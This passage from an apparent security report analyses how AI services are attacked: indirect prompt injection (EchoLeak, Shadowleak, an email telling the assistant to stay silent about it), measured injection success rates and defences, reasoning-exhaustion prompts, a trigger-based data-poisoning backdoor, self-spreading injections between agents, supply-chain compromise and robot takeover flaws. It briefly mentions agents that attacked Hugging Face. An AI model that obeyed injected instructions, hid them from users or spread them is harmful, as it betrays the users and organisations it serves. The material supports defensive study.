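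Similar attacks preceded EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email caused the assistant to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Shadowleak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, was harder to notice because the agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own network might have seen nothing.

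### Measured success rates

Experiments give some idea of how often indirect prompt injection works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the attacker could write part of one item that the agent would read. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause.

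In most scenarios the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and give the user a normal-looking summary that left it out. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because real attackers usually know less about their target. The competition didn't compare added defences, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested.

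Anthropic's system card covers newer models, with and without a defence called *probes*, software that inspects what an agent's tools return and flags anything resembling an injected instruction. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, tested the models with a fixed set of attacks that had worked in its contests. It also trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then had it make 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models.

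| Model | Fixed attacks, one attempt | Trained attacker, no probes | Trained attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 9.70% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.42% of attempts, 20 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 of 40 scenarios |

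Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker beat it more than three times as often as it beat Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also resisted nearly all the fixed attacks on coding tasks, so the difference isn't explained by the fixed attacks covering other kinds of task. A company that chose a coding agent by its resistance to known attacks could easily pick the weaker one. The less capable Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the trained attacker better than any model in the table. Without probes, the attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts against Sonnet 5.

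Vulnerability to attack also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

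Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the defence. They built agents on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and gave them tasks on local copies of ten websites, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The attacker added a routine-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Its button led to the attacker's sign-in page, a page asking for permissions or a malicious file, and the screenshot didn't show the button's link address.

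Without any defence, the pop-up attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs with an agent that saw only screenshots. A detector called SnapGuard cut this to 24.3%. When the attacker could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds using the detector's reports, the success rate rose to 78.3%. Averaged over ten defences, the revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. A larger model might resist better. People also click on such pop-ups, but the experiment did not compare the agent with human users.

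### Why a low average is weak protection

With probes switched on, the trained attacker succeeded in only 0.39% of its attempts against Opus 5. It made 8,000 attempts in all, 200 at each of 40 scenarios, so about 31 of them worked. If every scenario had been equally hard, the chance of breaking any one of them within 200 attempts would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0039)^200 ≈ 54%

and the attacker would have broken about 22. In fact it broke 11. The successes were concentrated in those 11, where about one attempt in 70 worked, while 5,800 attempts at the other 29 achieved nothing. The average of 0.39% therefore describes neither group. An owner whose agent does work like that in the 11 weak scenarios has much less protection than the average suggests, and she may not know which group her agent belongs to.

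An older test shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and the targets equally hard, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. So some targets withstand repeated attempts, but an attacker who can make a hundred gets into most of them.

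An attacker can also keep a message that worked and send it to other people. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If 1,000 employees use the same assistant in much the same way, such a message might work on about 500 of them. Their assistants share a common cause of failure, as two shut-off channels running the same software do.

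Attackers can also refine an attack on one model before using it against another, which avoids repeated failures on the target that might raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues refined pop-ups against Qwen and showed them, unchanged, to agents built on two other models. On average, 84% to 95% of the attacks worked, depending on the model and the type of agent. However, attacks developed on a weaker model don't always transfer. In the competition, none of the attacks that had succeeded against a larger Qwen model worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

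Developers can easily miss these weaknesses if they test a defence only against known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, using plenty of computing power and some human ingenuity, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They deliberately set no tight limit on resources, so an attacker with only a few hours would probably succeed less often.

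### What the defences cost

The most obvious remedy is to separate trusted from untrusted content, since mixing them causes the problem. A simple way to do this is to put markers around part of the text and tell the model which part to trust. This makes the model almost no less useful, but the model still reads everything as one stream and may ignore the markers. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence of this kind called Spotlighting. Known attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, while attacks designed to defeat it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

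In a stronger version, the software decides the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before a model reads any email. A model may then take a delivery date from a supplier's message, but nothing in the message can add a step, such as forwarding a file. The date may still be false. The assistant also can no longer handle a request like "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the steps depend on what the client wrote.

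Companies can also exclude external email from answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. Reddy and Gujral think this would have stopped EchoLeak, but concede that Copilot would then miss some relevant information. For example, if a supplier has just postponed a delivery by email, an employee who asks when it is due would get the old date.

A model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and limiting its permissions reduces what it can do when that happens. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft. An email assistant needs the inbox, and much of what arrives there comes from strangers, so in practice its owner has to stop it from sending data out. The assistant can then neither send replies nor look anything up on the web. It can still do harm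 within the inbox, for instance by marking an email about a contract deadline as read.

A third approach is to ask the user to approve any consequential action, such as a payment. This works best when the requests are rare and the software shows the real recipient and amount, since a misled model might misstate them. It is less useful when the harmful step looks trivial, as in EchoLeak, where the step was loading a picture. Few people would tolerate a request for every picture.

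Automatic checks can reduce the number of questions, but they also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested a guard called DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task. When the agent read both the page's code and a screenshot, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs, and 74.1% of the revised attacks still succeeded. When the agent saw only screenshots, DeAction raised 5 false alarms in 60 runs, but 88.3% of the revised attacks succeeded.

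They also retrained a different detector on their own pop-ups. It then stopped every attack in the test, but also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 38.9% for the other. If one pop-up in 1,000 were hostile, the higher rate would mean about 766 false alarms for every real one, and users would soon switch the detector off. The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers compare it with success rates for the original pop-ups, which they had used to train the detector, and give no result for an attacker who revises his pop-ups to get past the retrained version.

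### How much agents inherit

Some security specialists think agents are less novel than this suggests. In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If an employee can open a salary file she doesn't need, her assistant can open it too, and anyone who misleads the assistant may get the file. The remedy is to remove the unnecessary access, which the company should have done before it deployed the assistant.

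Restricting access works well for delegated permissions. It works in part for training data and model files, because a hospital can restrict who edits the records it trains on, but not who writes the web pages that its supplier collects. It helps a little with memory, but an assistant still needs to write its own notes and can record a false one from a message that the sender was entitled to send. It helps least with sensors, because a person can leave a notice in front of a camera without an account on the system.

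The objection doesn't address the mixing of instructions and data. In EchoLeak, the employee may have had legitimate access to her files, Copilot had the same access because it acted on her behalf, and anyone was allowed to send her an email. Tighter access controls would have reduced what the attacker could steal, but would not have stopped the model from following the attacker's instructions.

A better form of the objection is that software obeying a hostile email is new, but organisations already know the problem from their employees, who also read instructions and information in the same email and sometimes obey the wrong ones. Con artists exploited this long before computers, and offices have developed defences, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or phoning a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. On this view, these defences should also work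 for an AI agent, because they don't depend on whether the reader believed the message.

The comparison with employees is less reassuring when many recipients get the same message. If a fraudster writes to 1,000 employees, some will probably fall for it, but another may report it within minutes, and the company can then warn everyone. Copies of one model are much more likely to react alike, and the EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email.

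## How attacks reduce the availability and reliability of AI services

An attacker who cannot make a model follow the instructions in a hostile email may still be able to overload it with requests so that it cannot answer other users. This kind of attack, called denial of service, requires only the ability to send requests, not access to the model's files. A public AI service cannot block all requests from strangers without also shutting out its customers.

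### Floods of traffic

The simplest attack sends a server more traffic than it can handle. In a *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attack, the traffic comes from thousands of machines, often cameras and home routers that criminals have taken over, so blocking any one of them makes little difference. Attackers can also use *amplification*, sending small queries to public servers with the victim's address forged as the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. If a 60-byte query produces a 3,000-byte reply, an attacker sending 20 megabits a second can direct one gigabit a second at the victim.

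Between July and September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) stopped 18.2 million floods, about three times as many as in the same months of 2025. About 98% stayed below one gigabit a second, which is more than enough to overwhelm a server, and 96% ended within ten minutes. People can seldom respond that quickly, so filtering has to be automatic. Floods above 1,000 gigabits a second fell from 805 in the previous quarter to 251, possibly because police had dismantled four large networks of hijacked devices. One of these was Aisuru, which Cloudflare's engineers had wrongly suspected during the company's outage in November 2025.

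Attackers have targeted AI companies for years. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reports that OpenAI attributed an outage in November 2023 to traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a longer disruption in January 2025, when its assistant was ahead of ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free apps. According to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025), it lasted several days, and the security company NSFocus detected three waves of DDoS traffic, one each day from 25 to 27 January.

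DeepSeek limited new registrations in response to what it called "large-scale malicious attacks". It did not specify the kind of attack, and a surge of legitimate new users may have caused part of the trouble. Existing users could still log in, according to the company's statement in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. The limit protected their access by turning newcomers away in the week when more people than ever wanted to join, so the attacks still made the service unavailable to some people.

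### A few expensive questions

A language model generates its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. A *reasoning model* also writes out its working before it answers, and how much it writes depends on the question. Whoever sends a request can therefore influence how much computation it requires.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short puzzles that would keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. They rewarded it according to an estimate of how long the target model would reason. A small program made each estimate from the target's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds, because waiting for the full reasoning would have slowed training more as the puzzles improved. The puzzles drew an average of 18,759 tokens from ten models, including versions of Claude, GPT and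 Gemini, which was six to seven times as many as ordinary questions drew. They also resembled questions a normal user might ask, and in one test a filter that checked both questions and answers caught only 1.6% of them.

The researchers then simulated a service in which one request in ten was an attack and no answer could exceed about 32,000 tokens. The attacks took 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled roughly half as many ordinary requests as before. For a tenth of the requests to take that share, each must run about 16 times as long as an ordinary one:

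(0.1 × 16.2) / (0.1 × 16.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 64.3%

Subscribers pay the same however long the model reasons, so the provider bears most of the cost of an attack. But an attacker would need an enormous number of accounts to send a tenth of the requests received by a service with hundreds of millions of users. Small providers, and companies that run a model on their own server, are much easier to overwhelm.

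In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a small AI server that had four old gaming graphics cards. They sent ten prompts a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, so each minute of the attack added about forty minutes of work. After about 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and requests began to fail. On a larger server with 16 processors, a similarly slow stream of prompts cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal and made responses up to 100 times slower. Finding a prompt that worked cost about two cents for one commercial model and 44 cents for another.

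A limit on requests from each sender would have protected the hospital's triage model from the analyst's overnight program, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sends only ten prompts a minute, each needing a lot of computation. Limiting the length of answers kept the small server at its normal speed only when Li and colleagues cut every answer off at 128 tokens, about a paragraph, which would make most assistants useless. A fairer method is to make requests take turns, with the server sending each unfinished request to the back of the queue after, say, 1,024 tokens. A hostile prompt can then no longer hold the server for minutes at a stretch, but it still uses computing time, and an honest user with a hard question also has to wait longer.

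An attacker may not need an account to attack an AI service. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of the field, describes *OverThink*, an attack that hides decoy puzzles in public web content. A reasoning model that reads this content while answering someone else's question also works through the puzzles. It can use up to 46 times the usual number of reasoning tokens, but it still answers the question correctly. An accuracy test would therefore miss the attack, and the user would notice only a long wait or an unexpectedly high bill. The survey also describes an attack through training data, in which poisoning less than 1% of the examples produced a model that generated text without stopping when its input contained a trigger.

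Public figures do not show how much AI service downtime attacks cause. The analytics company Ookla counted days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The measure exaggerates the trend for any service that was gaining users, because more users complain about the same fault. Complaints also don't reveal a cause, but the causes that providers have published for their recent outages are mostly routing errors and failed maintenance, which better protection against attackers would not have prevented.

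### How to measure an agent's reliability

A service can also respond promptly but incorrectly. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which does not show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

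*Consistency* is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, a task's score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 80%. One always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, so it scores 1. The other solves each task in four runs out of five, so it scores 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't fully rely on the second because it may fail at any task.

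*Robustness* compares an agent's success rate under altered conditions with its normal rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. *Predictability* measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

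The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required the agents to browse the web and work with files. The other set had 26 tasks from a simulated airline help desk. The researchers left out 24 others that earlier work had found to contain errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random with 20% probability.

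Over two years, new models improved much more in accuracy than in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the help desk tasks and barely on the web tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools, but many did noticeably worse when someone reworded an instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models judged their chances of success better and broke fewer rules. The results come from only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each, so they may not hold for other kinds of work.

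### What the scores leave out

The study measures behaviour under natural variation and accidental faults, and states that it does not test attacks. Making tools fail at random 20% of the time reasonably imitates a bad network, but an attacker could choose when the tools fail, such as when the agent is halfway through a payment.

Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. One request in 1,000 concerns an order that the customer paid for in two currencies. The agent gets these right only 2% of the time and otherwise refunds too much, while it gets 99% of all other requests right. Its average success rate is

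(0.999 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.02) ≈ 98.9%

A fraudster who finds the weakness will place only orders in two currencies, and the agent will fail on 98% of them. The average of 98.9% is still a fair description of orders from honest customers.

The consistency score doesn't reveal the problem either. It is (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96, for ordinary requests and (2 × 0.02 − 1)², or about 0.92, for two-currency refunds, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. Consistent failure helps a thief, who can count on it, as much as it helps an honest user, who can avoid the task. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal the problem. If the shop tests the agent on 165 random requests, there is about an 85% chance that none involves two currencies.

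Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a stricter rule, under which a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, evidence, and a stated range of operating conditions that includes hostile ones. The shop could then claim 98.9% for honest customers but would have to admit that it had no figure for dishonest ones. To get one, it would have to pay people to look for weak points, and the result would depend on their skill and how long they looked.

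### Failing together

Running several agents and taking the majority answer improves reliability less when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents each answer correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, and the two extra agents add expense without improving accuracy. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

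Companies that use the same supplier can have outages at the same time, as Cloudflare's customers did in November 2025. On 23 July 2026, during routine network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers, the maintenance system included more devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a whole region. OpenAI (2026) reports that some users of ChatGPT and its other services encountered errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the routes before noon, but the supplier's automatic DDoS protection then dropped traffic in other regions.

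Businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models could lose service that day because of an accident at a supplier with which they had no contract. An attacker who removed the same routes would affect the same businesses without attacking any of them directly.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Software packages create the same kind of dependence, and customers often don't know they have it. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages.

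According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the maintainers ran on their code. Criminals had compromised the scanner and apparently used it to steal the credentials needed to publish new versions. The source code on GitHub contained no malicious code, so a programmer who inspected it would not have detected the attack.

The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that give access to other machines, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. One version ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. If it found the credentials for a *cluster*, a group of computers managed together, it also tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster.

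The company FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware had a bug, which is also how Triton was discovered at the Saudi refinery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a code editor add-on had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine without anyone asking for it by name. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed.

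Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but a security alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), reports that PyPI quarantined them almost exactly three hours after the upload. The most specific figure for the attack's reach is a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, relayed by Willison (2026) in *LiteLLM Hack*. Downloads don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly and some downloaded copies never run.

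In the same count, 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. The remaining 12% had *pinned* their dependency, meaning they specified which versions they would accept and so ignored the new ones. Pinning also protected customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation. However, a program that ignores new versions also misses security fixes until somebody changes the version number by hand.

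The theft was mainly a breach of confidentiality, but it also reduced availability. Anyone who had installed a malicious version had to replace every password and key on the machine, and each program that still used an old one stopped working until someone updated it. LiteLLM published no new versions for almost a week while it checked its release process. FutureSearch was little affected and lost no user data.

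### Messages that spread between agents

The malicious package tried to copy itself from one machine to the rest of a cluster. A prompt injection can spread similarly without a program if agents read one another's messages. For example, an attacker might email an AI office assistant instructions to forward a file and to include the same instructions in everything it writes. When the assistant sends a summary to a colleague's assistant, the instructions arrive from a trusted source inside the company. If the second assistant follows them, it passes them on as well.

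Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated this kind of spread in *Agent Smith* (2024), using images in place of emails. They built up to a million agents on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads both pictures and text, and gave each agent an album of images. In every round the agents chatted in random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and showed it to the other, which saved it. The researchers placed in one agent's album a picture they had altered so that agents would tend to choose it and would then produce harmful text. With a million agents, nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds, without further action by the researchers.

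Such growth is easy to overlook early on. If the number of carriers doubled in each round, only about a thousand agents in a million would be affected after ten rounds, and all of them after twenty. But the experiment was close to ideal for the attacker. All the agents ran the same model, the researchers could examine its inner workings while designing the picture, and every agent met strangers constantly, whereas an office assistant mostly writes to the same few people.

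A message spreads if each agent carrying it converts, on average, more than one other before someone cleans up the carrier. Suppose each carrier writes to 20 other agents. At the success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, it would convert 1.7 of them if they all ran the weakest model (8.5%), and the message would spread. If they all ran the strongest (0.5%), it would convert 0.1, and the message would soon die out. But an attacker would start with a message that had already worked, and such messages often work again. At a 50% success rate, each carrier would convert ten others, leaving the company very little time to react.

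Agents can also lose control of a task as they pass it along a chain, even when no attacker is involved. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents delegated work to other agents, which delegated it further. In some arrangements, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions even though the agents completed more of their tasks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also passed working methods to one another on their message board, although nobody had planted anything there.

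### Random losses and targeted ones

The damage a failure causes also depends on where in a network it happens. Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed this in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000) by comparing two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and the same total number of links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links, while in the other a few hubs had many links and most nodes had only a few. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones.

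Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the network with hubs hardly changed the distance between nodes, because a random choice nearly always falls on a poorly connected node that few routes run through. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the distance. In the network without hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference. A map of the internet behaved like the network with hubs. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no noticeable effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the distance.

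When an AI provider fails, its customers usually cannot reach the service by another route. Suppose that 1,000 businesses use 41 AI providers, one of which serves 600 of them while the other 40 serve ten each. If a random provider breaks down, there is a 98% chance that only ten businesses lose service. An attacker, however, can choose the large provider and cut off all 600 of its customers. Someone who had seen only random breakdowns in this market, even over many years, would therefore overestimate how well it could withstand an attack.

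Moving the 600 businesses to 60 small providers would remove the hub but might well increase the total number of outages, because large providers can afford much better protection. A small server that a one-gigabit flood would overwhelm may be quite safe behind a network the size of Cloudflare's. The model also assumes that an attacker wants to remove the hub. The people who compromised LiteLLM gained more by leaving it in place, because a package that still works keeps delivering whatever they put into it.

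### When a second provider helps

The usual remedy for outages is a backup provider. Claude's API was down for 0.54% of the time in the 90 days to late August 2026, a rate of about 47 hours a year. If a business could switch instantly to a second, equally reliable provider whose failures were independent, both would be down together for about 15 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause, as with the two shut-off channels on the storage tank, they would be down together for about five hours a year, which is twenty times as long but still far less than the 47 hours with one provider.

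Customers cannot easily find out what infrastructure two providers share. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without naming a site.

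Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, as it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX* adds that the deal covers the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre also in Memphis. The Claude and Grok outages may therefore have had the same cause, though neither company has confirmed this. A business that kept Grok as a backup for Claude may have had neither that morning. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to a routing error, so its timing may have been a coincidence.

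An outage at one provider can overload another, even if they share no equipment, because customers switch between them. If a provider with 60% of the market fails and all its users move to a provider with the other 40%, the second provider faces two and a half times its normal load. A backup provider that worked when one company tested it at a time of low demand may therefore be unavailable during a large outage.

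A second model helps against prompts that make a model reason endlessly if the two don't share the weakness, but the brand name is a poor guide to whether they do. Li and colleagues tested prompts they had designed for one Llama model on other models. Most had little effect on other Llama models or on unrelated ones, which usually stopped before 800 tokens. But the prompts often made models trained on the same DeepSeek data generate more than 4,096 tokens, even models from another family. A customer would have done better to compare training data than architectures, but few suppliers publish enough information to do so.

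The puzzles from *ReasoningBomb* prolonged the reasoning of all ten models tested, which came from several companies. This is probably because the puzzles are hard, and any model that reasons will spend a long time on a hard puzzle, whereas ThinkTrap's prompts exploit quirks of particular models. Changing providers therefore does little against these puzzles, but limiting the computation each user can consume works with any model.

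Using a second provider makes an outage much less likely, but it also makes a leak almost twice as likely if both companies receive the same confidential documents, because a break-in at either one is enough to leak them. The software that switches between the two is another shared component. FutureSearch used LiteLLM to work with a wide range of providers, but that range did not protect it on 24 March because every request went through the same package.

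The hospital's best backup for its triage model is to have nurses sort patients by hand, as they did before. This is slower, but it doesn't depend on the model's provider, cloud or software packages. The backup works only if nurses practise it from time to time and can still get patients' vital signs when the network is down.

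## AI connected to machines and infrastructure

The triage model only produces a list, so nurses can sort patients by hand if it fails and ignore the list if they see it is wrong. Other models send their output straight to a brake, a valve or a robot's leg, and people may not have time to step in. An attack on the software can then injure someone within seconds, and the injury remains after the software is restored from a backup.

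### How altered data can cause a crash

An attack typically becomes physical in four steps. Falsified input leads to a wrong decision, software turns the decision into a command, and the command puts the machine into a hazardous state, in which it can easily hurt someone. An attacker can start at any of these steps. The researchers who took over the Jeep Cherokee could send commands directly to the car's parts, so they didn't have to falsify any input.

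The University of York hosts guidance on autonomous systems that describes how such an attack could work. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher examined an experimental self-driving car. They used a standard method in which engineers take each data connection in turn and ask what would happen if the data stopped, came late or had the wrong value. Their version also considers deliberate tampering as a possible cause and includes security specialists on the team.

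Machine-learning components in the car detect objects, and a planner sets the target speed. The analysis found that someone who sent altered data to the planner could crash the car into an obstacle that its laser sensors had already detected.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the sensors detect a stopped van 30 metres ahead and the car can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

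speed² / (2 × 7)

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² stops in 13.8 metres, well short of a stationary van 30 metres ahead. If an attacker has raised the car's target speed to 80 km/h, it needs 35.3 metres and hits the van at about 31 km/h, even if the sensors and brakes work perfectly and react instantly. Testing only the object detection would not reveal the problem.

The attacker can also make the car stop. The car responds to some failures with an emergency stop, which is usually safe. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that stopping in the middle of a junction could be hazardous, and an attacker can wait until the car gets there.

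One recommendation is to check that the camera feed is working and that the picture is good enough. This would catch a broken cable or a dirty lens, but probably not an attacker who feeds the car a sharp recording of an empty road.

The study was an analysis on paper, and the car was a research vehicle not built to any automotive standard. The analysts also assumed a skilled attacker with expert knowledge of the car. They expect commercial vehicles to be better protected, but they defend the assumption of expert knowledge because anyone can buy one and practise on it.

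An AI agent that controls a machine repeats the steps from input to command continually. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons, acts and updates its memory. Errors can build up from one round to the next, and some actions are irreversible. For example, a single false position reading could send a warehouse robot into the wrong aisle, where it may then misinterpret what its cameras show.

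### Flaws in commercial robots and cars

Researchers have found ways to take over robots that are already on sale. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

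The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to give a robot their Wi-Fi details. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that Unitree had built a fixed encryption key into the software and the robots did not check the Wi-Fi details properly. An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore put commands where the network's name or password should be, and the robot would run them with full administrator rights. An infected robot could then find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without an internet connection.

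*CVE-2025-35027*, a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 7.3 out of 10. Such scores measure the effect on data and software. A two-kilogram robot and a two-hundred-kilogram robot would get the same score, so a factory owner needs a separate estimate of how the machine could injure someone standing next to it.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1 by Bluetooth, without pairing or a password. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that one of Unitree's cloud services would give any logged-in customer the secret key of any robot, without checking who owned the robot. Together with other bugs, this let an attacker move the robot, watch through its cameras and play sound through its speakers. Laflamme showed the attack spreading from one robot to another,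 but only with two robots in one room. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July and on 1 September released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics describes an INCIBE advisory that reports three flaws in the robot's controller app and lists no fix. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, steer it, watch through its cameras and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw would let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control.

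These flaws threaten both availability and safety. An attacker can make the robot useless at any time by triggering the emergency stop, or take away the remote stop when somebody needs it by cutting off the operator. A stop button on the robot's body would still work if its wiring did not depend on the same software, but someone would have to walk up to a moving robot to press it.

On 2 December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmation of a fix for only 127 of the 255 (50%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but it did not base this on proven attacks. The figures cover only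 flaws that researchers chose to look for and publish, so they don't show what share of robots on sale are vulnerable.

A flaw in a cloud service can expose many more machines than a flaw in Bluetooth. Another researcher found that an attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this on two vacuums he owned. While monitoring one region for 24 hours, he also saw about 674,000 serial numbers whose replies suggested that the devices had the command feature. The manufacturer fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything, whereas Unitree's customers have to update each robot. A central service therefore makes it easier both to attack and to repair every machine at once.

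The weaknesses in cars have shifted in a similar way since the Jeep, from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* describes this shift, which researchers found by comparing 413 flaws reported in automotive software between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade.

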